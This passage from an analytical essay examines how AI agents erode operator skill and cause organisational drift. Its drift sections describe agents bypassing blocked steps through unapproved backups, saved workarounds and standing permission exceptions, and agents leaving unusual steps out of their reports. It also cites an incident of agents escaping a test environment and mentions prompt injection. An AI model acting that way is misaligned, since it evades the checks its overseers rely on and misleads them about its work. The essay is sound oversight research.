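To pass, the agent must first signal that it is near its limit while it is still coping. In the website example, this means an alert at 14 servers, with an estimate of how long the remaining six will last. The analyst can record how long before saturation each alert arrives and compare that with the time operators need. False alarms also matter, because the crews in Rayo and co-authors' cases could miss the important cue among many others. Software can easily track some limits, such as spare servers or space in the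 context window. It is much harder for an agent to detect that it has misunderstood the problem, so the harness might also raise an alert after a set number of failed approaches.

The agent also has to hand over early and tell the operator clearly what it has tried, what it has changed and which actions are still running. A gradual handover is usually better than an abrupt one. For instance, the agent could keep adding servers for three hours while the operator looks for the fault. A handover works only if the operator still has the skill to take over, and that skill may fade as agents do more of the everyday work.

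The last requirement is to help others when they are stretched. Woods calls this reciprocity, in which one unit gives up some of its limited resources to help another and trusts that the other will do the same when their roles are reversed. People often fail at it when managers judge them only on their own targets, and an agent with a single assigned goal is in a similar position. Suppose a coding agent normally submits 30 changes a day, ten of them optional tidying, and the reviewers have fallen behind because of an outage. A helpful agent would hold back the optional changes and use its budget for something the reviewers need, such as reproducing the fault.

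The agent can do this only if its developers let it see the reviewers' workload and set its own task aside. They also have to specify whose requests take priority, or several agents may all help the same team. An analyst can test the arrangement by filling the reviewers' queue in a rehearsal, then counting the optional changes the agent still submits and measuring how much sooner the reviewers catch up.

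## Checking what operators lose when agents absorb everyday adjustments

An early, clear handover from an agent still fails if the operator can no longer do the job. Operators keep that ability partly through small everyday adjustments, such as restarting a stuck process or phoning another team to ask why its data is late. These adjustments give them practice, show them the system's current state and keep them in touch with colleagues. If an agent makes the adjustments silently, operators gradually lose all three. The cases that still reach them are mostly the ones the agent couldn't solve, so they are harder than the average case used to be.

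### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

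Taking over requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators change a setting in a plant, they take few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again. Operators also need practice to retain their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. They also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

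Monitoring is also difficult, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Automation can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of control. Resilience engineers call this pattern decompensation. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

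Much of this is reasoning from a small number of industrial studies, and it doesn't establish how fast skills fade. The manual skills matter less for an operator who supervises a language-model agent, but the argument about diagnosis still applies well. So does Bainbridge's concern that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time, and that later operators would not have their skills. Most people who now supervise agents also learned their jobs before agents existed.

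*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the whole field of human factors, which tends to treat variability in people's performance as a liability even though its own solutions depend on that variability. The same problem arises when an agent absorbs the everyday variation in a workplace, because operators learned to handle unusual variation by handling the usual kind.

### Skill, current knowledge and slack

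Operators can lose skill, current knowledge and organisational slack, and each loss needs a different remedy. Skill is the ability to diagnose and fix a problem. Current knowledge covers what the system is doing now and what has changed recently. Organisational slack means enough staff, time and authority to step in.

A nurse who returns from two weeks' leave still has the skill but lacks current knowledge. Bainbridge reports that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, had a similar problem with agent-written code. The developer wanted to make a very small change, such as adjusting a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" figuring out how the code worked. The developers in the study rarely watched their agents in real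 time, so they had little chance to build this knowledge.

Current knowledge also spreads through a team. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how engineers who take turns on call pass on what they learned from past incidents, and cites research that found gaps in this knowledge to be a leading cause of slow recovery. When an agent handles the incidents, the engineers have less to pass on.

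Anthropic (2025) found signs of this when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer said that debugging a hard problem by hand meant reading a lot of unrelated code, which built up a picture of how the system worked. Claude went straight to the fault, so there was less of this incidental learning. Another employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. But about half of those interviewed reported no change in how they worked with colleagues, and a senior engineer who missed junior colleagues' questions thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster. These are self-reports from employees of the company that sells Claude, and their replies were not anonymous.

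Operators lose slack when managers notice their spare time and give them other work, rather than through forgetting.

### A team of six

In a hypothetical example, a team of six operators handles 40 adjustments a month, so each person makes one every four or five days. An agent then starts handling 95% of them. This leaves the team two a month, so each person makes one about every three months.

If cases arrive at random, the gaps between an operator's cases are uneven. A particular operator has a chance of e⁻², or about 14%, of handling none in six months, and the chance that at least one of the six operators handles none in that time is about 58%. If the remaining cases were spread evenly over eight kinds of fault, an operator would see each kind about once every two years.

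The two remaining cases are probably the hardest of the original 40. The team used to make 19 easier adjustments for every hard one, and the easier ones taught it which server was slow that month and whom to call about it. The team now handles the hard cases without that preparation.

Suppose a manager sees the lighter workload and cuts the team from six to three. Each remaining operator would get a case every six weeks instead of every three months, so they would be in better practice. But if the agent stopped working, three people would have to handle the 40 adjustments that used to occupy six. A company that tested only its operators' skill would see the improvement but miss the loss of slack.

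### What studies have measured

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors detect growths during the examination. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some or all of the drop.

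A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each examination. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

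The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for people who supervise agents. When an agent fails, its operators are usually still used to having it, more like the Polish doctors, and they can't wait several months for their skills to recover. The doctors also got more practice than many operators of agents do, because the software only helped with detection and they carried out the examinations themselves.

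Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Their Anthropic experiment gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. The assisted group then scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz that everyone took without AI, which the researchers describe as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The assisted group was not significantly faster on the tasks on average.

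Shen and Tamkin's explanation supports the mechanism Bainbridge described. The programmers without AI had to resolve more errors, which probably taught them how the library worked. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, but they did not test agents.

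Another set of experiments took the AI away without warning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without an assistant, then gave everyone three more to solve alone. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the gap. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this and found a smaller gap in problems solved, 71% against 77%, and no significant difference in skipping. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers.

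*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles: people who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing practice tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among programmers on the rosters of elite contests, who may have been using AI alongside their practice.

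Studies of supervision measure something closer to an operator's job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking themselves, but often by rerunning an example that couldn't reveal the defect.

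Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold more widely, operators who lose the underlying skill can't make up for it by gaining experience supervising agents.

None of these experiments shows how well people cope with surprise. Finding growths, solving fractions and answering a quiz are familiar tasks with known answers. The task with hidden defects comes closest, but its description contained every requirement. The studies also tested individuals, so they don't show whether a team has enough slack. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies another gap. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning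 only on a small scale. The paper does not present current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. I think the evidence justifies checking for a loss but is too weak to predict how large it will be in a particular team.

### Three replies

One reply is that agents free people to work on rare problems. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents at Microsoft's Azure Networking that resolve more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types. Malik says engineers now have more time for new kinds of failure, but the paper doesn't measure how they spend that time or whether they now handle such failures better. At Anthropic, it was unclear where the saved time went. Output rose in almost every category of work, and employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Freed time can easily turn into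 more output, so a company that claims this benefit should compare the hours its operators spend on rare problems before and after it deploys agents.

Malik's system also shows two ways the rare problems could become harder. The agents' procedures come from watching engineers resolve incidents, so the agents will have less to learn from if engineers resolve fewer of them. And if failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to having agents only advise while people carry out the work. This precaution is sensible, but it returns the everyday work to the engineers just when they are likely to be busiest. In the team of six, the workload would jump from two adjustments a month to at least 40.

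Another reply is that nobody will need the lost skills. An Anthropic engineer admitted to "atrophying" but said the skills could come back if needed. Others compared the change to the earlier shift to programming languages that manage memory automatically, after which most programmers stopped learning how memory management worked. The argument is a good one for some skills, because agents have improved quickly and keeping people in practice at work they will never do again would be wasteful.

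The argument fails if someone still has to do the work at short notice or judge whether the agent did it properly. A company can check what would happen to each adjustment on its list if the agent were unavailable for a day. Some could wait, and a second system could handle others, provided it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, so nobody needs the skill to keep them running. The remaining adjustments are worth practising. Skills may come back over months, as the Norwegian trial suggests, but that doesn't help during an outage that lasts an afternoon.

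The most promising reply is that organisations can arrange for operators to practise. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. Some Anthropic engineers already do certain tasks without Claude to maintain their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks.

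If the agent gave back only four of its 38 adjustments, each of the six team members could handle one a month, and the agent's share would fall from 95% to 85%. These four should be of different kinds, and operators need to find out afterwards whether they got them right. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice and easier tasks may explain some of this, but the feedback probably helped.

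Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. Bainbridge was wary of a similar idea, because operators would stop trusting a system that seemed to fail more often. Planted errors may also have only a brief effect on vigilance. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

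Practice for surprises is harder to arrange, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge proposed training operators on faults known only to the trainer and teaching them general strategies for diagnosis. That seems right, but none of the studies described here tests whether operators trained this way cope better with faults that nobody anticipated.

### Checks an organisation can run

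**Operators should work without the agent for some periods.** They should know that these periods will happen but not when, so that they can't prepare. In the team of six, switching the agent off for two working days a month would leave people about four adjustments to make themselves, which is also the amount of practice they need. The first periods should cover work where mistakes do little harm, with someone ready to switch the agent back on. The analyst records how many adjustments succeed, how long they take and how often operators give up or call for help.

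The comparison needs a baseline, ideally from before the agent arrived. Four cases are too few to show much, but a year of such periods gives about 48. Over those 48 cases, a drop from 95% to 80% correct would mean roughly ten failures instead of two or three. A company that has already introduced its agent everywhere can still track changes from now on, or compare the team with one that uses the agent less.

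**Measuring the time to take over.** It helps to divide this time into parts, because the total doesn't show which of the three losses is responsible. The times below are invented and add up to the three hours operators needed in the earlier example of the agent that kept adding servers.

| Stage | Time | A long time suggests a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| From the alert until someone with authority starts work | 20 minutes | Slack |
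| From then until that person can correctly describe the state of the system and what the agent has changed | 70 minutes | Current knowledge |
| From then until the fix works | 90 minutes | Skill |

If the second stage grew to 190 minutes, a takeover would last five hours. The agent would then have to raise the alarm at 10 extra servers instead of 14, and a company that kept the old threshold would run out of servers two hours before the fix. Better training in diagnosis would do little to shorten this delay, but a clearer record of the agent's changes might help.

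Some of these rehearsals should take place at night, during holidays or while the team is dealing with something else, because a takeover on a quiet Tuesday morning with all six operators present shows very little about slack. The company should also check that the person on duty has permission to stop the agent and knows how, without needing to find a manager first.

The analyst picks five of the agent's adjustments at random from last week's logs and asks each operator what the agent changed, why, and whether the change is still in place. The analyst should not check the answers against the agent's own summary, because agents often leave out unusual steps. Operators should answer before they see the agent's explanation, which could bias their answers. They should describe the changes instead of rating how well informed they feel, because confidence can be misleading, as participants in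 Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed.

Operators don't need to remember every adjustment an agent makes, and they never knew about all of their colleagues' adjustments either. Asking them the same questions about a colleague's work gives a fair comparison. The most worrying gaps in their knowledge involve changes that are still in force and would matter if an operator had to take over, such as a switched-off feature or traffic that now runs through a backup.

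If operators do badly, sending them more reports may not help. Bainbridge observed that people required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having one operator explain the week's most important changes to the others would probably work better, and it also gives them a reason to talk. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes another approach, in which agents gather information and follow procedures that engineers have written. After an incident, an agent looks for gaps in those procedures, and the design encourages engineers to share what they know.

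Mitchell and colleagues warn that data about how well people supervise can turn into workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve their score. An operator who expects a poor takeover time to affect their pay may memorise last week's log or avoid calling for help. It is safer for managers to report the results of all these checks for the whole team and use them to decide how much work the agent should give back.

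## Detecting drift as agent workarounds accumulate

An operator who learns in March that an agent took a sales figure from an unapproved backup will probably object. If the figures keep arriving on time and are right, the operator may have stopped asking where they come from by September. This gradual move of everyday practice away from the rules or margins it was designed to keep is called drift. Each step is small, so people often recognise drift only after an accident. Three theories from the study of human organisations explain how drift happens, and each gives an analyst something different to look for.

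### Three theories of drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, developed the theory of practical drift from a friendly-fire accident. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

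The rules required fighters to check the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. As Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the helicopters visited one town in the zone so often that they were officially exempt from this rule, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The fighters arrived about an hour after the helicopters, and their pilots believed no friendly helicopters were there. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had reportedly complained that fighters kept locking radar onto their helicopters.

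Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, explains that such gaps can open up because designers often write rules for the worst case, in which every unit has to follow the plan exactly. Most days are easier, so people drop the parts that seem unnecessary, and the full rule goes untested until a bad day.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, the normalisation of deviance, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because seals in a booster rocket failed in unusually cold weather. Engineers had known about the problem for years. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on these theories, notes that the seals had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design goal was no joint failures. Managers approved formal waivers, and each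 safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The organisation openly changed what it would accept, so nobody had to break a rule in secret.

Those 24 safe flights were weak evidence. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) focuses on the pressures behind such changes. He pictures work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, which is usually hard to see.

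One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing at least 188 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew. People in each department were trying to save time or money, and none could see how decisions elsewhere had already weakened the ship's defences.

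Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft (2011), in *Learning from the past for pro-activity*, re-analysed the *Herald of Free Enterprise* accident with a FRAM model of 34 functions. They found no new causes, since they had only the official investigation report. According to that report, all the ship's masters sailed unless somebody told them about a problem. In FRAM terms, closed doors should have been a precondition for sailing, and the masters took silence to mean that it was met. On the day of the accident, the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. An operator who assumes that all is well because an agent has reported nothing makes the same inference, but agents often leave unusual steps out of their reports.

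The three theories would explain the sales example differently. In practical drift, the agent's users rely on the backup while the database team, which believes nobody reads it, starts clearing it at weekends. In the normalisation of deviance, everyone knows about the backup, and a monthly review lists its use as an accepted risk because no figure has been wrong yet. In Rasmussen's account, getting a new password takes an engineer 20 minutes, so the engineer and the manager both prefer the backup.

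All three theories grew out of disasters, which makes them easy to over-apply. Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding some before an accident proves little. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Hollnagel's argument that varying performance normally leads to "a drift to success", as people learn to handle uncertainty. An analyst therefore has to show that a safety margin has shrunk, not merely that people now work differently.

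### How a workaround outlasts the session

Because most agents start each session afresh, something outside the session has to carry a workaround forward.

Saved memory and instruction files are the most direct way for workarounds to carry over into later sessions. For example, if an agent's login fails once, it might save the note "sales database unreliable, use backup". An engineer renews the password an hour later, but a month later the agent reads the note and goes straight to the backup, even though the original obstacle is gone. People also add lasting instructions. If someone adds "don't ask before restarting the service" during a busy week, the instruction applies to every later session until somebody deletes it.

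An agent may also save its workaround as a script. A later agent or a new employee could easily mistake the script for the approved method, just as agent-written code can become the standard for new code. Old support tickets can have the same effect if agents search them for solutions, because a ticket marked "resolved" doesn't show whether anyone approved the agent's fix.

A standing permission exception lets an agent keep using a workaround even if no record of the workaround survives. A user who clicks "don't ask again" to finish one task usually grants broader permission than the task needs, and for longer than the task lasts.

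Retraining can put a workaround into the model itself. In an invented example, an agent finds that a password has expired in 100 sessions. It uses the backup in 40 sessions and gets the right figure in 38 of those. It asks for help or stops in the other 60, and 20 of those end with the right figure. If the developer trains the next model only on successful sessions, 38 of the 58 training examples (66%) use the backup, although only 40% of the original sessions did. The developer never chose to reward the workaround, and clearing the agent's memory afterwards wouldn't remove it.

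Drift also persists in the habits of people who have come to depend on an agent's shortcut. An accountant who has received the figure by nine o'clock for a year may schedule a meeting for half past nine. When a new version of the agent complies better with the written rule by stopping to ask for a password, the accountant sees a fault and asks the developers to fix it.

Forgetting can also work against drift. New employees learn shortcuts from their colleagues, and a manager can't erase what a team knows. An agent that starts with its original instructions and an empty memory has none of these shortcuts unless they are in the model itself. Clearing an agent's memory files is therefore a more thorough reset than retraining staff, as long as somebody knows which files to clear.

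### Separating the agent's drift from the organisation's

An organisation can drift even if its agent's behaviour has not changed since deployment. Suppose the agent attempts 40 unapproved actions a week, and the software and staff let 10% through, so four take effect. A year later, 12 a week take effect. The agent may now be attempting 120 while the checks are as strict as before, or it may still be attempting 40 while the checks let 30% through. An increase in attempts suggests that the cause is memory, scripts or a new model. If the checks have loosened, changing the agent would not fix the main problem. The analyst can tell these two cases apart only if the logs include blocked attempts.

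To look for drift, a company can keep a set of test tasks with known obstacles from the time it introduced the agent. The analyst runs each task several times in a copy of the company's systems with the original instructions and an empty memory, then several times with today's files, memory and permissions. If the model is the same in both setups, any difference beyond random variation comes from what has accumulated in the files, memory and permissions. If the company has changed models and the old one is still available, the analyst should also run the tasks on the old model.

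To detect drift, reviewers should compare an agent's current runs with the original baseline rather than with last month's runs. If an agent starts by taking an unapproved route in 3% of runs and the rate rises by one percentage point a month, it reaches 15% after a year. With 100 runs a month, each monthly increase would be too small to distinguish from chance, but the difference between 3% and 15% would be large enough.

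To look for drift in tolerance, the analyst can show approvers a mix of recent requests and requests the team refused a year ago, without saying which are which. If they now approve many of the requests the team refused, the analyst should ask why. They may have a good reason, such as the company's new ability to restore deleted files.

### Observations, arguments and a simulation

The best evidence about changing habits comes from records of how people use Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action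 to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That interpretation is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruptions therefore don't show that users were catching unapproved actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier. The product offers a setting for running without manual approval, so choosing it doesn't in itself break a rule.

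Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad as allowing every command. These figures come from real use, but the growing share could reflect more people adding rules, fewer people removing them, or a change in who uses the product.

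Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is direct evidence that approval can become a reflex within one session, but drift takes weeks or months. The testers were not working on their own projects, and those who received 50 requests may have worked differently from the rest. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

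None of these figures shows that an organisation has moved closer to an accident, and the case for that rests on arguments. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies treat model output as reliable although it isn't. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger is especially concerned about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and he argues that the absence of a successful attack is not evidence of good security. I agree, and I think past success is an even weaker guide here than it was at NASA, because attackers can wait until an agent has access to something valuable. The passage explains how drift could happen, but it gives no count of companies that have removed a safeguard and so doesn't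 measure whether drift has happened.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that four mechanisms they identify in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters also exist at leading AI companies, which write and enforce many of their own safety policies. The mechanisms are pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from reaching decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. Part of their evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's live systems. The incident shows what the agents could do, but not that OpenAI had gradually come to accept such behaviour.

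Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that "consistency is not proof", since departing safety researchers and revised policies could also be signs of a company that is learning. Dekker's objection applies because they chose their cases from well-documented disasters, which leaves out companies with the same four mechanisms and no disaster. They propose a useful test based on what policy changes follow, which should be new safety information if companies are learning and moves by competitors if they are normalising deviance.

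In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) studies changes in the agents themselves by simulating 847 workflows in which teams of agents worked together over long periods. Signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the projected success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. One proposed mechanism is that agents' outputs return as inputs through shared memory, so small errors build up. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a simulation can't show how often it happens in real systems. The paper's limitations section also refers to data from financial services, which is hard to reconcile with simulated workflows.

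Rath detects drift with a stability index, a weighted average of 12 measures that include how consistently agents choose tools and how often people have to intervene. Rath reports that drifting systems need about three times as many human interventions, but this finding is partly circular because the index already includes interventions. The average can also hide the most important change. Interventions have a weight of about 0.067, so if that measure fell to its worst possible value and the other 11 stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, well above the alarm threshold of 0.75. Analysts would do better to track the measures separately.

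### When exceptions accumulate

Permission exceptions are easier to count than most forms of drift, and a simple model shows how they build up. Suppose people add *a* exceptions a week and remove a share *r* of the existing ones. If *S* is the number at the end of a week, then the next week's number is

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)Sₜ + a

The number of exceptions stops growing when people remove as many as they add, which happens when rS = a, or S = a/r. The next table uses invented numbers, with no exceptions at the start and five new ones a week.

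| Time | 10% removed each week | 2% removed each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 33 | 46 |
| 26 weeks | 47 | 102 |
| 52 weeks | 50 | 163 |
| Eventually | 50 | 250 |

After ten weeks, the two teams look similar. Both add exceptions at the same rate throughout, so the team that ends up with 250 has been slower to remove them, not more willing to grant them.

The extra exceptions do little good. If people need each one for five weeks, about 24 of the 250 are still in use, compared with about 20 of the 50. The rest let an agent do things that nobody currently has a reason for it to do. Exceptions can also combine, as everyday variations do in functional resonance. There are 1,225 possible pairs among 50 exceptions and 31,125 among 250. Most pairs are harmless, but probably nobody has checked whether, for example, an agent can safely have permission both to edit supplier records and to make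 small payments.

A one-off clean-up has only a temporary effect. If the slower team cut its 250 exceptions to 50 but continued to remove 2% a week, it would have about 180 a year later. Giving every exception an expiry date works better. If the team adds five exceptions a week and each expires after ten weeks, the number settles at 50 without anyone having to remember to remove old ones, although people will have to renew some that they still need.

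In the model, *a* is constant. Under Vaughan's theory, it may not be, because each accepted exception can make the next seem more normal. If people add *b* extra exceptions a week for each one in force, the number in force settles at a/(r − b), as long as *b* is less than *r*. With a = 5, r = 10% and b = 5%, it settles at 100 instead of 50. If *b* reaches 10%, the number keeps growing. A company can check for this effect by plotting new exceptions per week against the number in force, though an increase in the agent's workload could produce the same pattern.

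### Signs to watch for

Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, argues that organisations facing competition keep adapting, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. The same pressures apply to agents. Andrew Hatch, an engineering manager at Cisco, told the software conference QCon SF that companies already want to cut the cost of running agents and give them more work.

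No indicator in the table proves drift, because each has a harmless explanation that the analyst should rule out.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number and age of exceptions | Many have no owner, and nobody remembers the reason | The agent has taken on new kinds of work |
| Use of a workaround when nothing blocks the approved route | The rate rises over several months | The company has approved the new route but not updated the rule |
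| Results on the original test tasks | More unapproved actions with today's files than with an empty memory | The tasks no longer match the real systems |
| Refusals by approvers | Refusals fall, and approvers miss more forbidden requests that the analyst has planted | The agent makes fewer bad requests |
| Reactions when the agent stops to ask | People complain, or switch off the checks | The agent asks about trivial things |
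| Dates on which managers relax a rule | The dates cluster before deadlines | Managers were responding to new test results |

The last row applies Barkett and colleagues' test to a company that uses agents. The test needs only a record of when each rule changed, who changed it and why. The reason should be recorded when the rule changes, because people can usually think of a safety reason afterwards.

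### When the workaround should become the rule

Sometimes the written rule needs to change. Dekker advises organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure before they order anyone to comply. Aircraft mechanics may lack the right tools or have half an hour to prepare a plane with several faults. Their unofficial methods make up for what the organisation doesn't provide. Strict compliance can also be dangerous. When smoke filled an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The aircraft crashed, killing all 229 people on board. It is uncertain whether a faster descent would have saved them.

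An agent's workaround needs more testing than a mechanic's before it becomes official. Mechanics' methods have usually survived years of use by people who understand the work, while an agent's workaround may come from one session and spread through a shared memory file to every copy of the agent within hours.

A company should first consider removing the obstacle. If the database password expires every month, automatic renewal could be cheaper and safer than approving the backup. If the obstacle can't be removed, somebody has to find out what the rule was meant to prevent. Success on ordinary days is weak evidence that a rule for rare events is unnecessary. Suppose a two-person check prevents a serious mistake in one change in 1,000. An agent that skipped the check on 200 changes would have about an 82% chance of causing no such mistake. To justify dropping the check, the company would have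 to plant that kind of mistake in a test and see whether something else catches it.

The people who rely on the old rule also have to know about the change. The exception for the helicopters in Iraq went wrong because they didn't. A FRAM model helps to find these people because it shows which functions use the output. In the sales example, the accountant needs to know that the figure may come from a backup and how old it is. The database team needs to know that the backup is now a resource for another function, so it doesn't clear the files at weekends.

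Once the company approves the new route, it should delete the old rule along with the exceptions, memory notes and scripts that the workaround left behind. Otherwise some sessions will follow the new rule and others the old workaround, which may have wider permissions. If the company rejects the route, it has to delete the same things and also give people a workable way to get the figure by nine o'clock.

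## Deciding how much latitude to give an agent

After approving or rejecting one workaround, a company still has to decide how freely the agent may look for others. An agent's latitude is the range of actions it may choose without asking. Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much latitude people should have, and each side can cite fatal accidents. In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, poured uranium into a tank with buckets instead of sending it through the prescribed pipes, and the radiation killed two of them. But the captain of the airliner that crashed near Halifax was following his checklists.

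### Two models of safety rules

*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) divides research on workplace safety rules into two models. In model 1, experts work out the best way to do a job and write it down, and operators follow it. Managers try to suppress violations because they expect them to cause accidents. In model 2, rules are local routines that skilled people build up from experience. Written procedures never cover every situation, so a large part of competence is knowing how to adapt them.

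Model 1 gives newcomers clear instructions and lets an inspector check whether people comply, but managers who follow it tend to add a rule for every exception. Model 2 copes better with exceptions. Its routines are often unwritten, though, so people outside the team can't check them or tell whether a departure is skilled or careless.

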